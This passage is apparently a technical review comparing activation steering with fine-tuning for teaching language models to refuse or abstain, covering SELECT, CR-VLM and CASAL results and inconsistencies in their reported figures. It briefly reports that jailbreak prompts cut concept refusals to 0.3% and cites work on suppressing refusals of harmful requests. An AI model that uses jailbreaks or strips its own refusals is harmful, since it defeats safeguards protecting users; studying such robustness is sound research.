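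A gate for questions about rivers only has to detect the topic, which is probably easier than detecting whether the model can answer. A gate for questions the model can't answer may therefore not reach the 79% to 91% specificity that steering achieved on single concepts.

SELECT tested one severe change in how questions are asked. On 30 concepts with Llama 3.1 8B, Vasisht and colleagues added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and reported the worst result from a set of ten. With either steering or SFT, the model refused only 0.3% of questions about the assigned concept, compared with 67% with few-shot prompting. This is a much harsher test than a new question format, because ordinary users who ask about an obscure player don't try to defeat a refusal. Still, neither steering nor SFT produced refusals that automatically held up when the wording changed.

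The models date from 2024, and the ones that Vasisht and colleagues steered and fine-tuned have between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

### A later comparison in models that read images

*Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from CASAL's, also compared plain steering with fine-tuning on assigned topics. It tested four models that answer questions about images. Each model had to answer questions on one permitted subject, such as biology, and refuse all others. LoRA fine-tuning used 200 examples from inside the permitted subject and 200 from outside it, and the test used the same number of new questions of each kind.

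The plain steering vector comes from contrasting activations with and without a system prompt instructing the model to refuse. Humans judged the replies, and the figures below are averages over the four models and three permitted subjects per dataset.

| Dataset and method | Refused outside the subject | Refused inside the subject |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, plain steering | 2% | 2% |
| ScienceQA, fine-tuning | 52% | 1% |
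| MMMU, plain steering | 23% | 24% |
| MMMU, fine-tuning | 56% | 9% |

With plain steering, models refused permitted questions as often as forbidden ones. Fine-tuned models were clearly selective, but their refusal rate outside the subject ranged from 7.5% to 100%, depending on the model and subject. Yang and Liu's group attributes this unreliability to the small number of training examples.

This result is much worse for steering than SELECT's, and the vector's design explains much of the difference. On ScienceQA, the models almost never obeyed the instruction to refuse. The contrast was therefore mostly between a model about to answer and the same model about to answer after reading an extra instruction, so the vector could capture little about refusal. The steering also had no gate, so it was applied to permitted and forbidden questions alike.

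The group's own method, CR-VLM, fixes both problems. It builds the vector by attaching the start of a refusal, such as "Sorry," to each forbidden question. It also trains a small network that determines how to change the activations for each question. Without the part of the training that protects permitted questions, the system refused 95% of forbidden questions and 97% of permitted ones in one test. Adding that part cut refusals of permitted questions to 0.5% and left refusals of forbidden ones at 95%.

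CR-VLM refused more forbidden questions than fine-tuning in 41 of 48 comparisons, which covered 24 combinations of model and subject, each scored once by human judges and once by a language model. CR-VLM trains a network on the same kind of labeled examples as fine-tuning, so its success provides little evidence about plain steering. The training and test questions also came from the same datasets and the same division of subjects, so none of these results measures transfer to a new domain.

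### Tests on questions the model can't answer

Recent steering experiments on genuine ignorance, including those of Itai and colleagues and *Dr. No*, mostly lack a fine-tuning baseline. Yang and colleagues include fine-tuning baselines on unknown questions, but compare them with CASAL rather than plain steering.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) tested a plain intervention on 400 questions about unknown cities, films, players and songs. It changed one sparse-autoencoder latent in a Gemma model at the token for the name. Without the change, the model abstained on 37.0% of the questions. Setting the latent near the top of its normal range raised this only to 38.5%, and setting it to nearly four times the highest value it reached without intervention raised it to 49.0%. Because all the questions were about unknown entities, the experiment did not measure over-abstention. It also had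 no fine-tuned model for comparison.

*DeclineCraft* does not test a steered model, but its fine-tuning results are similar to those of SELECT. It concludes that abstention tuning shifts models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving that trade-off. The models tuned with Trust-Align declined many more answerable questions than before. If they had mainly declined questions they would have got wrong, their accuracy on the rest should have risen sharply. Instead, it rose from 50.3% to 52.2% in the 3-billion-parameter model and fell from 60.5% to 57.4% in the 7-billion one, so the choice of which answerable questions to decline was close to random. Part of the reason is that Trust-Align teaches a model to decline whenever the retrieved documents lack the answer, while *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge.

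## Training the steering effect into the weights

CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning), which Yang and colleagues developed at Meta, combines steering with fine-tuning by training one layer to reproduce the effect of a steering vector. "Amortized" means that the steering is learned once, in training, instead of being applied at every question. The paper also compares CASAL with three kinds of fine-tuning on unknown questions from new sources, a comparison that few other steering studies make.

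### From vectors to training targets

CASAL has five steps:

1. Sort the training questions into known and unknown by sampling ten answers to each, with the threshold of seven given earlier. (The paper's main text garbles the rule for unknown questions, but its algorithm box is clear.)
2. Build a difference-in-means vector v from the activations a(x) at one chosen layer. It points towards abstention, and the opposite vector, −v, points towards answering.
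3. Compute a target activation for each question. For an unknown question the target is a(x) + αv, and for a known question it is a(x) − αv, where α is the steering strength.
4. Copy the weights of the chosen layer into a small network. Feed it the stored activations from the layer before, and train it until its outputs are close to the targets.
5. Put the trained weights back into the model.

The training in step 4 minimizes the squared distance between the network's output â(x) and the target t(x):

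loss = mean of ‖t(x) − â(x)‖² over U + mean of ‖t(x) − â(x)‖² over K

where U and K are the unknown and known questions. The loss doesn't include any reply text, so the model never sees a written "I don't know" during this training. It has to turn the new activations into an abstention with its later layers, which stay as they were.

In the two-number example, the clean vector is (2, 0). At a strength of 4, the target for the LeBron James question is 1 − 8 = −7, and the target for the Wilson Brown question is 3 + 8 = 11. The model declines when the value is above 4, so it would answer the first question and decline the second. The gap between the two grows ninefold, from 2 to 18.

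### Why the shift depends on the question

The labels are available only during training. In use, the direction in which the retrained layer shifts an activation depends only on the activation it receives from the previous layer.

A constant vector couldn't do this job. The two halves of the loss count equally, so if the layer added the same shift c to every question, the loss would be

‖αv − c‖² + ‖−αv − c‖² = 2α²‖v‖² + 2‖c‖²

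which is smallest when c is zero. Training can therefore only make progress by shifting different questions differently. If the layer could learn any function at all, the best shift would be

αv (2p − 1)

where p is the probability that a question with this activation is unknown, assuming that both groups are equally common. At p = 0.95 the question gets 90% of the full push towards abstention, at p = 0.05 it gets the same push towards answering, and at p = 0.5 it stays where it is. This is close to the graded gates described earlier, except that training sets the gate and the gate can also push towards answering. A real layer will only approximate the formula.

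The learned gate can fail in a new domain for the same reason as the others. If it switches direction at an ignorance number of 2, it pushes both medical questions from the earlier example towards abstention and both multiple-choice questions towards answering.

The loss also doesn't stop the layer from using the topic. Llama-3.1-8B's results on PopQA vary widely by question type. The model knew the answer to 508 questions asking for a capital city and didn't know 112, while for places of birth the numbers were 33 and 542. A layer trained on PopQA could therefore reduce its loss by learning to treat capitals as known and birthplaces as unknown, and the paper doesn't mention balancing the question types.

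The loss also covers only the last token of the question, although the retrained layer processes every token, including those of the reply. Broad damage seems unlikely, since accuracy stayed at 68.0% on MMLU and went from 77.5% to 77.0% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Yang and colleagues say they still have to test long answers and reasoning models, among other cases.

### From trivia to questions about entities

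The transfer tests compare CASAL with SFT, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several replies to each question and makes the better ones more likely.

The paper counts every reply to an unknown question as either an abstention or a hallucination, so the abstention rate on these questions is 100% minus the hallucination rate. Subtracting the over-abstention rate from this gives a simple measure of how well a model separates unknown questions from known ones. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that declines both groups equally often scores zero.

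In the hardest test, Yang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA. Each pair of percentages below is the hallucination rate followed by the over-abstention rate.

| Method | TriviaQA (training data) | Separation | EntityQA (new) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.2% / 9.1% | 43 | 50.7% / 12.9% | 36 |
| SFT | 30.6% / 21.2% | 48 | 23.1% / 29.8% | 47 |
| DPO | 20.6% / 13.9% | 65 | 18.3% / 22.0% | 60 |
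| GRPO | 14.0% / 21.4% | 65 | 12.8% / 17.3% | 70 |
| CASAL | 18.2% / 9.3% | 72 | 11.7% / 13.8% | 74 |

CASAL has the best separation on both datasets. On EntityQA, it leads SFT by 27 points, far more than the spread the paper reports for either method. It leads GRPO by only 4.5 points, and GRPO's two error rates have spreads of 4.2 and 5.6 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

SFT does poorly on TriviaQA even without a change of domain. Its sensitivity d′ is about 1.3, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model, so SFT made the model more likely to abstain but no better at choosing when. The evidence that CASAL's steering-based training transfers much better than fine-tuning is weak when the comparison is with GRPO, although a comparison with SFT alone would support that conclusion.

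### Smaller changes of source

In two other tests, the training and test data differ less. One trains on the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA and tests on the web part. The other splits PopQA into two groups, though the paper doesn't explain how. The table gives the separation scores.

| Method | TriviaQA Wikipedia (training data) | TriviaQA web (new) | PopQA group 1 (training data) | PopQA group 2 (new) |
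|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43 | 41 | 6 | 7 |
| SFT | 61 | 49 | 63 | 55 |
| DPO | 63 | 50 | 64 | 56 |
| GRPO | 62 | 49 | 62 | 55 |
| CASAL | 71 | 56 | 64 | 57 |

The methods nearly tie on PopQA. On web trivia, their hallucination rates are also close, from 32.4% for CASAL to 35.4% for SFT. CASAL leads there by 6 or 7 points, mostly because it declines fewer known questions (11.7%, compared with 15.1% to 18.1% for the other methods).

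Surprisingly, performance fell more with the small change, from Wikipedia trivia to web trivia, than with the large one, from TriviaQA to EntityQA. With the small change, every method lost 11 to 15 points, and CASAL lost the most. With the large change, SFT lost 1 point and DPO lost 6, while GRPO and CASAL did better on EntityQA than on TriviaQA.

EntityQA may be an easy test. Most of its unknown questions are about obscure players, films, cities and songs, and Ferrando and colleagues found that models represent whether they recognize such names. A trivia question can be too hard even when it is about something famous. If EntityQA is easier for this reason, its result is weak evidence about transfer to other domains, such as medical questions with familiar terms. Overfitting may also explain part of the drop on web trivia, if the "training data" column includes the questions the models trained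 on.

### Figures that don't agree

Several numbers in the paper conflict with each other, and some of the conflicts affect the ranking.

The untrained model's EntityQA results in the transfer table probably contain a copying error. The hallucination rate of 50.74% and the accuracy on known questions of 95.82% are identical to the figures the paper reports for the web part of TriviaQA. Another table in the paper lists the untrained model's accuracy on EntityQA as 88.59%, and its over-abstention rate as 8.94% instead of 12.89%. The separation score of 36 is therefore unreliable, and so is any claim about how much each method improved on it. The comparison between the trained models doesn't depend on these results.

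CASAL's reported hallucination rate on TriviaQA fell from 28.83% in the first version of Yang and colleagues' paper (September 2025) to 18.23% in the December version, while its over-abstention rate and accuracy stayed the same to the second decimal place. With the earlier figure, CASAL's separation on TriviaQA would be 62 instead of 72, and it would rank below both DPO and GRPO. The change affects a ranking only in the December version, because the transfer tables in the first version had no fine-tuning baselines.

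The SFT and GRPO baselines also vary between the two transfer tables. The untrained model's TriviaQA figures are identical in both (48.20%, 9.06% and 94.22%), which suggests that both tables use the same Wikipedia questions for training. Yet SFT's separation is 61 in one and 48 in the other, and GRPO's hallucination rate is 22% in one and 14% in the other. Two runs of the same method can apparently differ by more than most of the gaps between methods, and the spreads reported within each table don't capture this variation.

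It is also hard to tell whether the baselines were good. According to the appendix, the preferred reply in each DPO pair answers and the rejected reply refuses. Pairs like these would teach the model to answer everything, but DPO cut hallucinations by more than half, so the description must be incomplete. The appendix also omits GRPO's rewards, which matter because Liang and colleagues found that removing the penalty for needless abstention nearly doubled over-abstention in their model.

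### What the keyword search counts

The scoring may hide some of CASAL's advantage. On EntityQA, the CASAL model's accuracy on known questions was 95.8% and its over-abstention rate was 13.8%. These add up to 109.6%, so at least 9.6% of the replies must have counted as both correct answers and abstentions. This can happen because a reply counts as an abstention if it contains a phrase such as "difficult to" or "do not have", even if it goes on to give the answer.

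If 95.8% of CASAL's replies to the known questions contained the right answer, it can't have truly declined more than about 4% of them. The corresponding upper limits are 13% for DPO, 15% for GRPO and 19% for SFT. CASAL's accuracy is 10.5 points higher than GRPO's, well outside the reported spread. But the paper's other table gives CASAL's accuracy on EntityQA as 89.9%, and it's unclear whether that model was trained on TriviaQA or EntityQA, so the size of this advantage is also uncertain.

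The search may also miss real abstentions. The appendix includes ten replies from the CASAL model to "What is the religion of Father Jean Bernard?" Most are plain abstentions such as "I am unable to verify who Father Jean Bernard is," but none contains a phrase from the list in the same appendix. The experiments may have used a longer list, but if they didn't, the paper overstates CASAL's hallucination rate.

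Other replies are harder to classify. In one, the model says it has no information about Father Jean Bernard, then offers to talk about a different French priest. A human judge might call that an abstention, a hallucination or a bit of both. Models trained with different methods also decline in different ways, so a keyword search could give two methods different scores for the same behavior.

### No row for plain steering

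The transfer tables omit the most relevant baseline, which is the same vector applied while the model runs. Yang and colleagues compare CASAL with plain steering only in the layer-by-layer sweep discussed earlier, which doesn't involve a new domain. The tables therefore don't show whether CASAL transfers better than the steering it learned from.

They also can't show which part of CASAL produces the benefit. Unlike plain steering, CASAL chooses the steering direction for each question and changes the weights. A probe trained on the same TriviaQA activations could choose whether to apply v or −v at run time. If this did equally well on EntityQA, the benefit would come from choosing the direction for each question and not from changing the weights.

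All the text tests used short factual questions, and none changed the question format or the reason the model didn't know the answer. Yang and colleagues also trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on questions about photographs of food and landmarks. CASAL's separation was 41 on the food questions, about the same as SFT's. On landmarks it was 66, compared with 56 to 58 for the other methods, but its hallucination rate there had a spread of 8.3 points. These tests show that CASAL works on another kind of input after training on it, but they don't test transfer from one kind of input to another.

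### How much CASAL saves

With 640 training examples, CASAL matched or beat the hallucination rates that SFT, DPO and GRPO reached with 12,800. This is plausible because learning one shift from stored activations is a much narrower task than learning to write whole replies. In a specialist field with few labeled questions, needing less data may matter more than a lead of a few points.

The paper estimates that CASAL needs about 30 times less computation than LoRA. In Llama-3.1-8B, CASAL can train a single matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 weights, which is about 1% of the weights that full fine-tuning would train and takes about 1% of the computation per token. LoRA also trains few weights, but it has to run the whole model to produce a reply. The paper estimates that LoRA needs a third of the computation of full fine-tuning, which is roughly 30 times as much as CASAL. This estimate leaves out the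 computation needed to pass error signals back through LoRA's frozen layers, so the true ratio for this stage is probably higher.

However, it covers only the final training stage, not sampling ten answers per question, recording the activations, or searching for a good layer and strength. SFT and DPO also need the sampled answers, but the search is extra work, and Yang and colleagues chose different settings for each type of model. A training run usually takes two to five minutes on one H100, a graphics processor common in data centers.

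The model runs without an added vector or separate gate, but like the abstention-trained models that Zhang and colleagues tested, it has a single answer rate unless someone edits its weights again.

There may be an easy way around this. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference whether they trained the first matrix of the layer's feed-forward block, the second, or both. If only the second matrix changes, from W to W′, the layer's shift is (W′ − W)h, where h is the input to that matrix. Using W + λ(W′ − W) instead would multiply the shift by λ, so an operator could halve or double it without retraining. The paper doesn't test this scaling, which would restore control only over the size of the shift, not over which questions it moves towards abstention.

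### Related methods since CASAL

Yang and colleagues published CASAL at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and reported the same headline savings in the abstract. No other group appears to have repeated its transfer tests. Huang's review of 116 works, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), mentions the approach only in passing because corrections trained into a model need more preparation than the methods the review covers. GeoDe, An and colleagues' method, also starts from hidden states but uses them to choose training examples for ordinary fine-tuning.

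Learn-to-Steer, a baseline in *TRACESTEER* (2026), works much like CASAL. It trains a separate network to predict a steering vector for each input, using contrast-based vectors as the training targets. Because this network stays outside the model, an operator can still switch it off.

*Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a difference-in-means vector into edits to individual components of the model. It uses the same vectors for plain steering and for the weight edits, and keeps them fixed across all test sets. CASAL's transfer tables lack this comparison. However, the behaviors *Steer2Edit* tests include safety refusal and shorter reasoning, and its safety vector comes from contrasting refusals of harmful prompts with ordinary helpful replies. A version for abstention would need to contrast known and unknown questions.

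An experiment on a quite different task suggests that training towards target activations can do more than imposing them directly. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fine-tuned a model to represent positions in a line of text more sharply, which improved its predictions of where lines break. Copying the sharpened part of the activations into the original model had no effect, but copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. The training had therefore made useful changes that its loss didn't target. Some of CASAL's results could likewise come from changes outside the direction of v. A good CASAL result therefore doesn't prove that the vector itself transfers, and if a plain vector fails, CASAL trained from it might still work.

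It is unknown whether abstention trained this way would survive further fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tests this for other behaviors in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. According to the paper, weight matrices can absorb a projection, which removes the part of an activation along a given direction, but not a constant added vector. The experiments used projections to suppress refusals of harmful requests, and separately steered models towards brief replies. The paper's subtitle, "behavioural recovery without weight-edit reversal", indicates that the old behavior can return even though the edit is still in the weights. Shen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning wiped out abstention that models already had, and CASAL's change to a single layer has no special protection against this.
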